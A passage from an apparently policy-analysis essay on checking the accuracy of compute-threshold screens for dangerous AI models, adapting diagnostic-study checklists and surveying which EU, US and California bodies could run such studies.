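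QUADAS-2, published in 2011, helps readers judge whether a study's results are biased and whether they apply to the reader's own question. The *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form* asks, among other things, whether the investigators enrolled a consecutive or random sample, fixed any threshold in advance and gave all patients a reference standard. Its successor, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026, according to the University of Bristol. Whiting and Rutjes (2025) explain that reviewers now judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole study. This suits compute screens well, because a study that examined only flagged models can give a sound estimate of positive predictive value but not of sensitivity.

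Adapted to compute screens, the checklists come down to a few facts that any claim about accuracy should state:

- the danger in question, and the test result that counts as showing it
- the compute line, and which stages of training count towards it
- the list of models, its date, and the number in each class
- how many flagged and unflagged models the investigators examined, how they chose them, and how many developers refused
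- whether both groups had the same tests, tools and number of attempts, and whether the evaluators knew the models' compute
- the version of each model, and the time between recording its compute and evaluating it
- the full two-by-two table, with the weights and margins of error
- who paid for the study

The item on what the evaluators knew is included because evaluators who know a model's compute may try harder with large models. Kohn and colleagues describe a similar problem in a study of heart failure. The cardiologists who made the final diagnosis had seen each patient's chest X-ray, and an enlarged heart on the X-ray was then found to be the best clinical predictor of heart failure. A model's compute can be only partly hidden from evaluators, because they can infer something about it from the model's speed and price.

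A complete claim for the running example could still be short: "On 1 December the screen flagged 50 of 1,000 listed models. We ran the same tests on all 50 and on a random 300 of the others, and found 15 dangerous models among the 50 and 1 among the 300. We estimate sensitivity at 83%, and are 95% confident that it is at least 56%."

### Who could run such a study now?

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers, but they don't extend to random checks of unflagged models. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model only to check whether its developer is complying with the law, if the documents the developer supplied are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks in a model already classed as having systemic risk.

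Once the Commission has grounds for an evaluation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows it to request a model's weights, its source code and the same access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. Independent experts can carry out the evaluation on its behalf.

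Models that a compute screen doesn't flag can still be examined if they raise suspicion. The Commission's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can alert the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, regardless of how much compute the model used. Under *Article 90* of the EU AI Act, the Commission may then use its powers to investigate, and it can designate a model on grounds other than compute. But the models that the panel suspects are not a random sample of unflagged models.

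The European Commission may be able to obtain missing compute figures. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets it request information it needs to assess compliance. Developers must notify the Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold, so it has a good argument for asking developers of models near the threshold for their compute totals. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own tasks.

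American officials are less well placed to run such a study. The White House framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models is voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, so it gives nobody the right to test a model without its developer's consent. The government's testing centre, CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office, which has raised doubts about the centre's independence. Those doubts would matter for a study whose results could decide which companies a law covers.

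California's Department of Technology could use the study in its yearly review of the definition of a frontier model. But SB 53 does not require developers of unflagged models to test them, and sources disagree about how much the state can verify even for flagged models. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and her co-authors describe the law more favourably, saying it trusts companies to manage risks while empowering government bodies to verify their claims, but they also say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

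Universities and nonprofit evaluators could start by testing a random sample of unflagged open-weight models, which requires no new powers. They would need money, secure facilities for the more dangerous tests, and ideally the legal protection for good-faith safety research that Brundage and colleagues recommend. If they used the same tests that the AI Office uses on flagged models, they could combine both sets of results in one table. Any dangerous model they found could give the scientific panel grounds for an alert. The study would not cover closed unflagged models, including any frontier models below 10^26 FLOP, so its estimate of sensitivity would apply only to open-weight models.
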